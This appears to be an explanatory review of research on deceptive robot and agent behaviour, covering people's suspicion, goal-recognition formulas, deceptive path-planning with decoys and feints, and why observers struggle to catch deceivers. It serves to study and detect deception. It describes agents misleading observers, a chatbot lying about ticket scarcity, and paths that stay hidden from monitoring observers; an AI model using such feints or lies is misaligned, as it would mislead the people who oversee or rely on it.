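# When people start to suspect that a robot or AI agent is deceiving them

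## What it means to be misled by an agent, to suspect it, and to blame it

Robots and AI programs can mislead the people who watch or talk to them. Sometimes the designer intends this, as with a robot opponent that feints in a game, and sometimes it is an accident of how the machine moves or phrases things. Psychologists, roboticists and computer scientists study how people judge an agent's honesty while the evidence is still coming in, and how often they get it wrong, either by missing a deception or by suspecting an agent that isn't deceiving them.

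*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) describes a simple case. A robot arm faces two bottles on a table. It reaches towards the left bottle, then swings across late in the movement and takes the right one. In one of the paper's experiments, a person plays against the robot and has to work out which bottle it will take and grab that one first.

The player can make three separate judgements about this movement. The first is which bottle the robot is going for. A player who answers "the left one" has a false belief, and that is all "being misled" means. The second is whether the movement might be a trick. The third is whether the robot, or somebody behind it, meant to mislead. Dragan and colleagues asked about the goal and the intention separately, after the round was over. Of their 12 players, seven thought the robot had deceived them on purpose and five did not. The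 researchers did not ask what players suspected while the arm was still moving, so they have no record of the second judgement.

These judgements can easily occur separately. In another of the experiments, viewers watched videos of the arm that stopped partway. One viewer saw the arm begin to turn towards its real target but decided that it was still going for the other bottle, "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". That viewer was fully misled and suspected nothing, having found an innocent explanation for the evidence on the screen. Viewers can also make the opposite error and suspect an agent that is not misleading them. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues gave viewers a button marked "Suspicious", and viewers pressed it in 23% of the runs in which the agent took the best route to a harmless goal. And a player who sees through the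 feint and grabs the correct bottle can be certain of the robot's bad intentions without having been misled.

### Deception

Deception is behaviour that causes or maintains a false belief in an observer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, attribute a similar definition to psychologists and add that computer scientists have had to widen it to cover machines that have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The nearest thing a program has to a belief is the probability it assigns to each possibility.

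Much of the work on deceptive movement divides deception into showing the false and hiding the true, a distinction it takes from the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley (*Cheating*, 1982). General Wolfe did both at Quebec in 1759. His army climbed a goat trail up the bluff behind the French position, where the French commander thought no army could come, and his advance unit spoke French to the guards. Pappa and Dirie (2025), writing for a cyber-security conference, still start from this distinction when they design deceptions.

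A robot arm reaching for the bottle on the right shows the false when it bends its path towards the one on the left. Researchers call this an exaggerated path, and the left bottle is the decoy goal. The arm hides the true when it takes an ambiguous path up the middle, so that both bottles remain about equally likely targets until the last moment. Chatbots can do the same with words. A chatbot selling concert tickets shows the false if it writes that two seats remain when there are two hundred. It hides the true if it answers a question about extra charges with a long, accurate account of the seating plan.

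Hiding the true fits the definition less well than showing the false. Someone who watches the arm go up the middle and cannot tell which bottle is next lacks a true belief but does not hold a false one. Masters and colleagues stipulate that a step is deceptive if some other goal looks at least as likely as the real one, so a tie counts. In practice, people may not stay undecided. Dragan and colleagues were surprised by how many viewers of an ambiguous path felt very confident that the robot was "clearly" heading to one side.

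The definition leaves out intention, for good reasons. *Cheating* points out that a victim can be surprised without there being a deceiver. David astonished Goliath with the sling, but he only meant to kill him. The philosophical paper *Deception as Mimicry* defines deception by its function, on the model of a species that gains an advantage by resembling another, so intentional deception is only one kind. A functional definition suits machines, since a robot may follow a misleading path because an optimisation program found it, and it is unclear what the robot itself could have "meant".

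Observers still form opinions about whether a robot meant to deceive and who is to blame. Of the five players who did not think the robot had tricked them on purpose, two thought a programmer had made the movement by hand. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) describes a survey in which 498 people each read one of three stories, in which a robot misrepresents the outside world, conceals an ability or inner state, or displays one it lacks. Readers of the concealment story often pointed to parties other than the robot, such as its designers. Readers rated the misrepresentation and the false display about equally deceptive but generally approved of the misrepresentation and disapproved of the false display, so calling an act deceptive does not settle the question of blame. Readers learned from the story what the robot had done, so it had no chance to mislead them, and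 the survey is evidence only about blame and related judgments.

### Suspicion

Social psychologists had an account of suspicion long before anyone applied it to robots. Fein, Hilton and Miller (1990) wrote that "To be suspicious is to be uncertain, but uncertain in a special way", meaning uncertain about another's motives. Earlier, Deutsch's *Trust and suspicion* (1958) had described a suspicious person as expecting a "malevolent or undesired" outcome. Together, these accounts describe suspicion as an observer's uncertainty about an agent's motives, along with the thought that those motives may be hidden or harmful.

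It follows that certainty ends suspicion, so a guard who is sure that the robot is stealing boxes no longer suspects it. *Suspending judgment to create value* (2010), a set of negotiation experiments, makes a similar distinction between suspicion and distrust. A distrustful negotiator expects bad motives, while a suspicious one finds the other side's motives ambiguous, considers more of them, and is more willing to look for information. This account does not require a threat, and it is probably too broad for robots, because a viewer may be puzzled by an odd movement without thinking that anything is wrong.

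Suspicion belongs to the observer, not the behaviour, as Masters and colleagues insist. The same actions may look innocent to one person and alarming to another, depending on what each expects, knows and is willing to risk. If a robot stands for a minute beside a hospital scanner, a technician who knows that it is waiting for a door to open will not be suspicious, but a guard who has just heard that someone has tampered with the robots may call for help. Inspecting the robot's path alone therefore could not reveal how suspicious an observer would find it.

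Suspicion also has more than one source. *Different sorts of suspicion* (Bownds, 2012) describes a bargaining experiment in which Bhatt and colleagues separated the baseline suspicion that a situation creates from the suspicion that the other player's behaviour adds. Experiments with robots and chatbots mix the two whenever the instructions mention deception, because the warning raises the baseline before the agent has done anything, and any suspicion the agent's behaviour causes is added to it.

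Suspicious people also do not necessarily read others better. *The role of suspiciousness in understanding others' goals* studied conversations between two people and found that more suspicious listeners were less accurate about their partner's goals in one condition, when the two had conflicting goals and the listener had attention to spare. They were less accurate because their guesses leaned towards the negative.

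Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, extended this literature to automated systems. "State-level" suspicion is a passing condition rather than a standing tendency to be suspicious. They define it as simultaneous uncertainty, extra mental work (such as thinking up other explanations for a discrepancy), and a perception of possible ill intent. The mental work is the main addition. It distinguishes suspicion from a vague bad feeling and gives researchers more signs to look for, such as slower decisions or more requests for information. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, saw both signs in operators of unmanned ground vehicles who grew suspicious without having received an alert. Bobko and colleagues also argue that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger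 it, so a person who relies on a system may not start looking for other explanations.

The ill intent is harder to attribute when the other party is a machine. A user may attribute it to the machine, its maker, or an intruder who has taken control of it. A user may also suspect a machine that isn't deceiving anyone. In a US Air Force research programme that built on this definition, one experiment tried to arouse suspicion with flashing screens, slow web pages and stilted English, all of which a badly made system could produce without any deception.

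*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) summarises the same programme, which developed a 20-item questionnaire for state suspicion. The programme also found, in preliminary results from about 370 people, that suspicion rises, levels off and then declines. The researcher had predicted the decline, reasoning that being suspicious is tiring. If suspicion does decline this way, a single question at the end of a session can miss suspicion that was strong ten minutes earlier.

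### Guessing the goal, with or without a warning

To say when an observer is wrong about an agent's goal, researchers need to explain how observers infer goals from movement. Computer scientists call this inference goal recognition. A program starts with a list of possible goals and compares the agent's actions so far with an efficient route to each. The more closely the actions match a route, the more probable that goal becomes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an escort driver in Paris has three possible destinations. If the car turns into a street that leads sensibly to only two of them, the third becomes unlikely, but the observer needs more evidence to choose between the other two.

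People seem to reason in a similar way, at least sometimes. Viewers misled by Dragan and colleagues' robot arm explained that its first movement would have been inefficient if it had been reaching for the other bottle. That inference is sound when an agent isn't hiding its goal, and a deceptive path exploits it.

A naive observer, human or algorithmic, assumes that the agent is not trying to deceive, while an aware observer has heard or assumes that it may be. If a robot moves towards the left bottle, a naive observer expects it to choose that bottle. An aware observer may take the movement as a feint and expect the right one, which is a mistake if the robot is honest. How far an observer should discount appearances depends on how often agents deceive and in what way, so there is no general rule.

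Liu and colleagues told their 69 human participants that the agent might try to hide its destination, but the algorithm that judged the same kind of paths did not account for that possibility. A gap between the participants' scores and the algorithm's could therefore come from their different assumptions or from differences in reasoning ability.

Many of these experiments use checkpoints, fixed fractions of a path at which the observer has to give a judgement. Liu and colleagues showed people 25%, 50% or 75% of a path and asked how likely each destination was. Checkpoints make it easy to compare different agents, or people with programs, but they show only roughly when judgements change. If viewers are typically wrong at 50% and right at 75%, the change could have happened anywhere between those two points.

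### Hits and false alarms

Researchers count a hit when an observer calls a deceptive agent deceptive, and a false alarm when the observer says the same of an honest or harmless agent. The hit rate is the share of deceptive agents that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest or harmless agents that the observer flags.

A hit rate means little by itself, because an observer who flags every agent will catch all the deceptive ones without being able to tell them from the harmless ones. Viewers in Masters and colleagues' experiment pressed "Suspicious" in 88.4% of the deceptive runs and 23% of the harmless ones. If they had pressed it in 85% of the harmless runs, the 88.4% would have shown only that they tended to press the button whether or not the agent was deceptive.

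The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common deception is. Suppose viewers with these two rates watched 100 robots, ten of them deceptive. They would flag about nine of the ten and about 21 of the 90 harmless ones, so around 70% of their alarms would be false. In the experiment, the agent was heading for a dangerous goal in four out of five videos, so a viewer who was quick to press the button did much better than they would among mostly honest robots.

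Viewers pressed the button about as often for an agent that went straight to a dangerous goal as for one that disguised its goal. The presses therefore show that viewers noticed danger, but are much weaker evidence that they noticed a trick.

### Which judgement each kind of study measures

Asking people whether they suspect a trick may put the idea into their heads. Psychologists who deceive research participants have long had to ask them afterwards whether they suspected it, and *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* describes several difficulties with this practice. Many experiments with robots instead infer suspicion from other evidence.

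| Kind of study | What happens | Judgement it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model of an observer | A program computes the probability of each goal, step by step | Being misled, for a simulated observer only |
| Guesses from part of a path | Viewers pick or rate destinations at checkpoints | Being misled |
| Guesses after a warning | Viewers do the same, knowing that the agent may deceive | Being misled; researchers can only infer suspicion from the guesses |
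| Suspicion button | Viewers press a button while the agent acts | Suspicion and its timing, though danger without trickery also triggers it |
| Game with a robot | Players act on what they believe, then answer questions | Being misled, from the action; intent, from the answers |
| Repeated encounters | People guess again after seeing how earlier rounds ended | Being misled, round by round; changed guesses hint at suspicion |
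| Conversation with a chatbot | People question it and judge whether it lied | Suspicion or a firm verdict, depending on the wording |
| Automated lie detector | People see a program's verdict and decide whether to accept it | Suspicion, under the influence of the program |
| Story about a robot | Readers learn what the robot did and evaluate it | Intent and blame |

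## How an algorithm judges a moving agent step by step

A goal recognition program gives every possible goal a probability after each step an agent takes. Researchers can therefore tell, without asking anyone, exactly when a path pointed to the wrong goal and how strongly. Most work on deceptive movement uses a cost-based version, which Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner put into probabilistic form in 2010.

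The algorithm relies on the principle of rational action, which assumes that an agent takes the route to its goal that requires the least effort, or close to it. Effort is usually measured as distance. Suppose a passenger has walked 40 metres into an airport terminal and is now 40 metres closer to Gate 5 but only 10 metres closer to Gate 9. The passenger has wasted no distance if heading for Gate 5, but 30 metres if heading for Gate 9. Rational passengers seldom waste that much, so Gate 5 is the better guess.

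### The formula

Ramirez and Geffner compared the cheapest plan that includes everything the agent did with the cheapest plan that leaves some of it out. For movement across a map, a much simpler calculation ranks the goals in the same order, as Masters and Sardina showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019). It needs only the place where the agent started and the place where it is now:

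Pr(g | s) ∝ Pr(g) × exp(−(cost(s, g) − cost(s₀, g)))

Here g is one of the possible goals, s₀ is the start and s is the current position. cost(s, g) is the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the current position, and cost(s₀, g) is the minimum cost from the start. Subtracting the first from the second gives the progress the agent has made towards that goal. Without cost(s₀, g), the program would always favour the nearest goal.

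Because of the exponential, each unit of progress one goal has over another multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. Pr(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before the agent moved. The ∝ sign means the program then scales the results to add up to one.

Dragan and colleagues, in their work on robot arms, model the observer with a formula of the same form. They measure cost by the squared speed of the movement instead of by steps. Their formula also includes the cost of the movement so far, but that cost is the same whichever bottle the robot is reaching for, so it cancels out.

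Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, derive the same form from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming as little as possible about the agent beyond a preference for efficient routes. Their version replaces the value of the most efficient remaining route with a softened value that takes in all the routes to the goal, and it also works when actions have uncertain results. A setting controls how much efficiency the observer expects. If the observer expects none, every goal stays equally likely, so the agent cannot mislead the observer, who can learn nothing from the path.

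### A worked example

In this example, an agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid, one square at a time. It starts at (0,0). Its real goal is at (3,8) and a decoy is at (−3,8), each 11 steps away. The observer has no prior reason to favour either.

If the agent walks straight up to (0,4), it is 7 steps from both goals. It has made 4 steps of progress towards each, so the odds are even. One step to the right, at (1,4), the real goal is 6 steps away and the decoy is 8. Progress is now 5 against 3, a lead of 2, so the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the real goal has a probability of 0.88. One step to the left of centre, the distances are reversed and the real goal's probability is 0.12.

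On this part of the grid, only the agent's column affects the program's estimate, because a step up brings the agent closer to both goals by the same amount. The program gives the decoy a probability of 0.88 as soon as the agent steps left from the start, and the probability is still 0.88 after eight more steps straight up.

A deceptive agent could use this by stepping left to (−1,0), climbing to (−1,8), then walking right along the top row to its real goal. The route takes 13 steps instead of 11.

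| Step | Position | Probability of real goal | Probability of decoy | Simulation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 to 9 | (−1,0) up to (−1,8) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 10 | (0,8) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11 | (1,8) | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| 12 | (2,8) | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.96 |
| 13 | (3,8) | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 | about −1 |

The last column shows the simulation value, a measure that Masters and Sardina introduced in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), where "simulation" means showing the false. It is the probability of the most likely wrong goal minus the probability of the real one. The observer is misled when the value is above zero, and a tie at zero still counts as deceptive.

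Liu and colleagues average the value over the path so far, which gives the route above a score of 0.32 on arrival. This average hides that the observer was strongly misled for nine steps and then right for the last three. In their tests with a naive program as the observer, the honest agent averaged −0.24 and the most deceptive agent −0.01. So even with the most deceptive agent, the program on average rated the real goal and the most likely decoy about equally likely.

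The program uses only the agent's start and current position, so it also makes a mistake that people would probably avoid. Suppose the agent walks to the decoy, doesn't stop, and continues to (−2,8). A human observer can see that the decoy was not the goal. The program still gives the decoy 0.98, because an agent heading there could well be at (−2,8). Masters and Sardina point out that a program of this type keeps rating the wrong goal as likely for some distance after a person would have noticed the deception.

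### Where the deception has to end

The last deceptive point is the last point on the path where some wrong goal looks at least as likely as the real one. In the example, this is (0,8), which the agent reaches after step 10. From step 11 onwards, the real goal looks more likely than any other.

An agent could put off this moment forever by walking in circles round the decoy, so Masters and Sardina measure how late the last deceptive point comes by progress towards the goal rather than by steps taken. They take the distance from the start to the goal, 11 here, and subtract the distance that remains at the last deceptive point, which is 3. The agent is therefore 8 steps closer to its goal by that point. The route that visits the decoy first takes 17 steps and deceives for longer, but its last deceptive point is also (0,8), so it makes the same progress.

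No route in this example can do better, and the reason is geometrical. Around each goal there is a distance within which that goal must be the most probable one, which Masters and Sardina call the radius of maximum probability. To find it, imagine walking from the real goal g along the cheapest route to the decoy g′. At first the real goal is the likelier of the two. The balance tips at the place where progress towards both is equal. If that place is a distance r from the real goal, it is cost(g, g′) − r from the decoy, and equal progress means:

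r − cost(s₀, g) = cost(g, g′) − r − cost(s₀, g′)

Solving for r gives the radius:

r = (cost(g, g′) + cost(s₀, g) − cost(s₀, g′)) / 2

In the example, the two goals are 6 steps apart and each is 11 steps from the start, so the radius is (6 + 11 − 11)/2 = 3. If there are several decoys, the radius is the smallest of the values calculated for each decoy.

An agent can't find a deceptive square inside the radius by approaching from another direction. Suppose it is 2 steps from the real goal. It must then be at least 4 steps from the decoy, because the shortest route between the goals is 6 steps. It has therefore made 9 steps of progress towards the real goal and at most 7 towards the decoy, so no square at that distance is deceptive. A deceiver gains nothing by pretending any further and, as Liu and colleagues note, should now head straight for its goal.

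The size of the radius depends on the layout. If the decoy stands directly behind the real goal, with the real goal at (0,8) and the decoy at (0,12), the formula gives a radius of (4 + 8 − 12)/2 = 0. An agent walking up the middle looks equally likely to be going to either until it stops. If the positions are swapped, the radius is 4, and the observer can identify the real goal as soon as the agent passes the decoy. Deception about a destination therefore usually ends some way before the goal, but a well-placed decoy can sustain it until the agent arrives.

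How long the deception lasts also depends on the observer's priors. The radius formula assumes that all goals start out equally likely. If the observer had started out 90% sure of the decoy, the real goal would have a probability of only 0.45 at (1,8), and the deception would last one step longer. The observer's general level of confidence, however, makes no difference, because multiplying all the costs by the same number makes the probabilities more or less extreme but leaves the goals in the same order.

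Also, in work on suspicion, Masters and colleagues use the radius to define loitering, which they describe as aimless movement at about this distance from a dangerous goal, so that the goal stays within reach without becoming certain.

### Why the honest agent is safe from this observer

An honest agent takes a shortest route to its real goal, so each step brings it closer to that goal by the full length of the step. No step can bring it closer to any other goal by more than that. If all goals have equal priors, a decoy can therefore become as probable as the real goal but never more probable, so an honest agent's simulation value is never above zero.

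How soon the program favors the real goal depends on which of the shortest routes the agent takes. If the agent goes right first, the program gives the real goal a probability of 0.88 after one step. If it goes straight up to (0,8) and then right, the odds stay even for the first eight of 11 steps, and the program clearly favors the real goal after the ninth.

Long ties are common on more realistic maps. Masters and Sardina set 50 problems, each with three extra possible goals, on maps of a kind used in video games. They compared the shortest path with several deceptive ones, checking each path at fixed fractions of the way to the radius of maximum probability.

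| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the real goal | 216 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy first, then to the real goal | 375 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to a point where the goals tie, then to the real goal | 245 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but avoiding every square that favours the real goal | 249 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

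By the reasoning above, the 78% on the first row should be ties, not cases where a wrong goal was ahead. Half of these ties are resolved by the midpoint, sooner than on the deceptive routes, and the program never has to retract a wrong answer. People find this harder than the program does, and the participants Liu and colleagues scored on the same measure misread the honest agent early on.

The last row is the more troubling result for anyone who hopes to catch deceivers by their odd behaviour. An agent can hide its goal at every step up to the radius by taking a path only 15% longer than the shortest one. On the small grid, hiding the goal adds no length. The route straight up the middle and then right is a shortest route, and it is also an ambiguous path whose last deceptive point is as close to the goal as possible. An honest agent that prefers straight lines and a deceiver that wants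 to keep its options hidden would move identically, so an observer who sees only the path cannot tell them apart.

### Programs that allow for deception

All of this assumes a naive observer. Masters and Sardina defend that assumption for first encounters, but they later developed a program that lowers its confidence when an agent behaves strangely.

*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) starts from a fault in Ramirez and Geffner's original formula. When an agent walks in loops, the formula gives the leading goal a higher probability with each loop, even though the agent's behavior makes less and less sense. When an agent zigzags, the formula can give one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a few steps later, give another more than 0.99.

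Their remedy is to measure how rational the agent's behavior is. For each goal, the program divides the cost of the cheapest route by the cost of the cheapest route that includes everything the agent has done so far, then takes the highest result. An agent on a cheapest route to any of the goals scores 1, and an agent whose path is wasteful for every goal scores lower. The program then weakens its conclusions by multiplying the cost differences by the score raised to some power. With a power of 2, when an agent circled on its way to one of three goals, the probability of that goal fell from 0.98 on the first pass to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 by the tenth, about what it would be if all three goals were equally likely.

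If confidence drops below a chosen level, the program can flag possible deception. This is closer to suspicion than anything in the naive version, but it is a weak signal. Deceit is only one of several reasons Masters and Sardina list for why an agent might look irrational. The agent might also be drunk, or it might be avoiding a difficulty or risk that the observer doesn't know about. A delivery robot that takes a two-step detour around a wet patch of floor wastes exactly as much effort as the deceiver in the worked example.

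The measure also responds late. In the example, the deceiver's first nine steps are a perfectly good start on a trip to the decoy, so its score stays at 1 while the program is most wrong about the goal. The score drops to 11/13, or 0.85, only when the deceiver turns back. The lower score then slows the program's shift to the correct answer, so at (1,8) the real goal gets 0.81 instead of 0.88.

Masters and Sardina prove that their correction never changes the order of the goals, in this example or any other, so the last deceptive point stays where it was. The correction helps against agents that loop and zigzag but does little against a single good feint.

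To be misled less by feints, an observer has to allow for them when it reads the evidence, which also makes it less sure of honest agents. Suppose the observer on the grid believes that one agent in five feints, meaning that it moves as an honest agent would if it wanted the other goal. After a step to the left, the probability the observer gives the decoy falls from 0.88 to 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.73. An agent that really is going to the left-hand goal gets the same lower probability, and however close it comes, the observer can't be more than 80% sure of its goal until it stops there. A guard who raises the alarm at anything below 85% would therefore stop every honest agent.

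If the observer believes that half of all agents feint, the step provides no information. Masters and Sardina cite the engineer João Hespanha for the advice that observers who don't know what to believe should decide as if they had seen nothing. An observer who thinks that most agents feint will take the step to mean the opposite of what it suggests, and so will misjudge every honest agent from its first move.

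*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game, so that the observer doesn't have to guess how often agents feint. An attacker heads for one of two goals. The defender knows only that one goal has a 60% chance of being the target and the other 40%. As the attacker moves, the defender places defences, which then stay where they are. The researchers solve for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own.

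At equilibrium, the defender measures what fraction of each move was new progress towards the likelier goal. It places its next defences at that goal with a probability equal to that fraction, and otherwise at the other goal. An attacker whose real target is the likelier goal must eventually cover the whole distance to it, so the defences it meets there add up, on average, to at least that distance, whatever detours it makes.

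Rostobaya and colleagues compared this defender with a naive one that uses Dragan and colleagues' formula and always backs the leading goal. On a map with obstacles, the attacker sometimes used the same early route for both goals. The average amounts of defence at the attacker's real goal were as follows:

| Attacker's real goal | Naive defender | Aware defender |
|---|---|---|
| The likelier one (60%) | 8.3 | 15 |
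| The less likely one (40%) | 15 | 6 |
| Both together | 11 | 11.4 |

The aware defender did much better when the route was a feint and much worse when it was not. Its overall gain was under 4%. On maps without obstacles, the aware and naive defenders made the same choices, so awareness brought no gain. These results come from simulated ideal players, and an attacker who set out to exploit the naive defender could probably make the difference larger. Still, they suggest that awareness mainly changes which mistakes an observer makes.

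Even an observer who knows that deception is possible may not reach a clear answer. In equilibrium, the aware defender's belief stays at exactly even odds for part of the attacker's route. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) describes a related game in which the defender is the deceiver and sometimes protects a decoy. The attacker knows that this may be happening but still ends up with beliefs of 0.53 and 0.47, at which both targets look equally good.

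*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) adds anomaly detection to an observer that reasons about the other agent's reasoning, to protect it against deceivers that reason more deeply than it does. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) uses a neural network that adapts over many encounters. Neither approach removes the difficulty, raised by Masters and colleagues, that almost any behaviour can later turn out to have been a trick, so nobody can compile a complete list of the outward signs of deception.

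### Modelling the target instead

A program could also look for the pressures that make people easy to deceive. In *Inside Deception*, a short paper in the *ToM4AI 2026* proceedings (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Peta Masters, Stefan Sarkadi and colleagues describe a workshop that tried to turn such pressures into formulas. Participants from fields such as cyber-security, marketing and psychology considered 21 factors that help deceivers. Five mainly conceal the truth, six build a false belief, and ten push people into acting without thinking.

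The participants chose two factors to work on. The first is repetition, especially through several channels. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, for example, the Allies supported their false invasion plans with dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and reports from double agents, so that each seemed to confirm the others. The second is urgency, together with scarcity, as when a seller says that only one is left.

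For urgency, they adopted a formula from earlier research, where it fitted the answers of 197 people better than two alternatives did. Time pressure is the time a person needs minus the time available, divided by the time needed, then converted to the rating scale in use. If a caller demands a bank transfer within 5 minutes and checking the story would take 20, the pressure is 15/20, or 0.75. The time available is how much time the person thinks they have, which a deceiver can manipulate. The same formula measures scarcity, with quantities in place of times.

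The formula for repetition is less convincing. It multiplies the square of the number of messages by the number of channels and by a measure of how the messages are spread over time. Sending eight evenly spaced messages instead of four over the same period roughly triples the score. But the research the paper cites found that repetition has the most effect the second time people hear a claim and adds less and less after that. The paper also proposes logarithmic growth for repeats from a single source, which the formula does not produce.

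Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues want to build these formulas into a program that imitates a fallible person, makes some of the same mistakes, and can warn that it may be the target of deception. Unlike path-based recognition, such a program would not need a list of possible goals. It would raise false alarms of its own, because a shop that really has one item left creates the same pressure as one that is lying. The workshop's notes suggest checking for contradictions, such as empty shelves when the goods are known to be available.

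## Guessing a robot's destination from part of its path

To test whether a path misleads people as well as programs, researchers show viewers a video of the agent that stops partway along the path. They ask viewers where the agent is going and, usually, how confident they are.

Dragan and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, two with a disc moving across a screen and one with a robot arm. They recruited viewers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short tasks for pay. Each person saw only one clip, because anyone who had already watched the robot turn away from a decoy might judge the next clip differently.

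### The paths people draw when they want to deceive

Before testing any viewers, Dragan and colleagues asked six members of the public and a senior animation designer to draw paths for the disc on 11 layouts. When asked for an ordinary path, all six members of the public drew a straight line from the start to the goal, which is the path that goal recognition programs assume.

When asked for a deceptive path, the six participants chose exaggeration by far the most often. On the nine layouts with two goals, they exaggerated towards the decoy in 67% of cases. Most of these paths went over the top of the decoy, and many circled it first, which some participants described as "hovering". In 14% of cases the path switched back and forth between the goals, and in 7% it went directly to the decoy and then to the real goal. Only about 5% were ambiguous. The rest used other tactics, such as moving as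 if the robot were broken.

The animator lined the disc up with the decoy, moved the disc towards it, and turned the disc away when it had almost arrived. He also drew a path that stayed ambiguous for most of its length, but he thought it was less deceptive because an observer would believe in the wrong goal for less time and with less confidence.

People also take longer routes to mislead an observer. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues asked 100 people to draw routes through an apartment to a fridge and back. Half of them drew for a thief who would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back and didn't want the crumbs to give them away. The return routes drawn for the thief were about two floor tiles longer than the other group's, but the routes to the fridge, where no crumbs would fall, were about the same length. This suggests that people can plan around what an observer will infer,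 at least when told to.

### From the first movement to the final turn

Dragan and colleagues then tested four paths on viewers. One went straight to the real goal, one was the animator's, and one was a hovering path drawn by a lay participant. A program computed the fourth, an exaggerated path that keeps the decoy as probable as possible under the formula described earlier.

The early clip stopped just after the animator's disc had lined up with the decoy. The middle clip stopped once the hovering had begun, and the late clip stopped near the end, after the disc had started towards the real goal on every path. After people who failed a control question were removed, 234 viewers remained, or about 20 for each clip.

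| Path | Early clip | Middle clip | Late clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the real goal | Misled very few | Misled fewer | Misled fewer still |
| Computed exaggerated path | Misled most | Misled most | Misled 35% |
| Animator's path | Misled many, but some saw the disc "veering back" | Misled most | Misled clearly fewer than before |
| Lay participant's hovering path | Misled most | Misled most | No significant fall |

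An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, found strong effects of the path (F(3, 222) = 47.78) and the stopping point (F(2, 222) = 39.87). The effect of the stopping point also depended on the path (F(6, 222) = 5.5). All three p-values were below .0001.

Dragan and colleagues placed the goals close together so that a straight path would not reveal the real one at once. Even so, few viewers misread the straight path at the start, and fewer did as it continued. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who had been warned about deception had more trouble with honest agents.

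By the late clip, 65% of viewers had identified the computed path's real goal, and the path was no longer significantly more deceptive than the straight one. Only about 20 people watched each clip, though, so the true figure could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. Dragan and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothness. The computed path curves gently, so it starts turning sooner than the animator's, and viewers noticed that "at the last second it turned towards the right".

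The lay participant's path misled people for longer than the animator's. Viewers also described the disc as hovering, the same word its designer had used. It's hard to tell how much of this success was due to the path's shape, because the researchers also followed each designer's instructions about speed. Most of the people who drew paths wanted the robot to dash at the end, before an observer could work out what was happening. Others argued that fast movement looks deliberate and that a slow robot seems unsure where it is going.

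### How well the formula predicted viewers' guesses

In a larger experiment, Dragan and colleagues compared three computed paths: one exaggerated, one ambiguous and one that switched between the goals. Clips stopped at six evenly spaced points, and the researchers kept answers from 313 people. Across all six points, the exaggerated path misled the most people, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching path (F(2, 310) = 77.98, p < .0001). All three differed significantly from one another.

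The formula had predicted the shape of all three curves. On the exaggerated path, viewers who saw longer clips were right less often. On the ambiguous path, the share of correct answers stayed fairly close to half. On the switching path, it rose and fell as the disc changed direction.

The levels did not match as well. The exaggerated and ambiguous paths misled more people than the formula predicted, and the switching path misled fewer.

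Part of this gap probably arises because the formula produces a probability, while each viewer names one goal. If every viewer of a clip believed that the real goal had a 30% chance, they would all name the decoy, and the share of correct answers would be zero, not 30%. Viewers could therefore assign the same probabilities as the formula and still look more misled than it predicted.

People can also see the disc turn, which the formula ignores. An algorithmic observer can remain wrong until late in a path. In one simulation in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), the observer was almost 100% confident that the decoy was the goal for several steps in the middle of the path and did not favour the real goal until nearly the 30th step.

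Dragan and colleagues suspected that their choice of stopping points had affected the result for the switching path. Many viewers will guess correctly if a clip ends while the disc is heading towards the real goal, but fewer may do so if it ends a moment later.

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *An Adaptive Markov Process for Robot Deception*, avoided this problem by recording guesses continuously. Participants moved a slider towards one of two targets while a simulated robot travelled. An error score of 0.5 means that a participant pointed to the wrong target about half the time. The first time people saw each path, the average error was 0.75 for the exaggerated path, 0.66 for the switching path and 0.60 for the ambiguous one. A different group, who watched a direct path in practice rounds, scored 0.1.

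The switching path therefore did better than the ambiguous path, the reverse of Dragan and colleagues' order. This fits their suspicion about the stopping points, although the two teams' robots did not follow identical paths.

Ayub and colleagues also object that a single guess in the middle of a path reveals little when there are only two targets, because a person has a 50% chance of being right by luck. The objection is sound for the ambiguous path, where random guesses would have produced much the same curve. It is weaker for the exaggerated path, because luck would not make most viewers wrong.

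Confidence ratings only partly solve the problem. Dragan and colleagues used a seven-point scale and counted confidence as positive when the answer was wrong and negative when it was right. The average would be close to zero if all the viewers were guessing, but also if half were certain of the right goal and half were certain of the wrong one. Only the viewers' written comments revealed that, on the ambiguous path, some were unsure and a surprising number were very sure.

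The comments also showed that some people judged the switching path by the disc's last movement, while others went by the side where it had spent more time. So two people could watch the same clip carefully and give opposite answers, each for a sensible reason.

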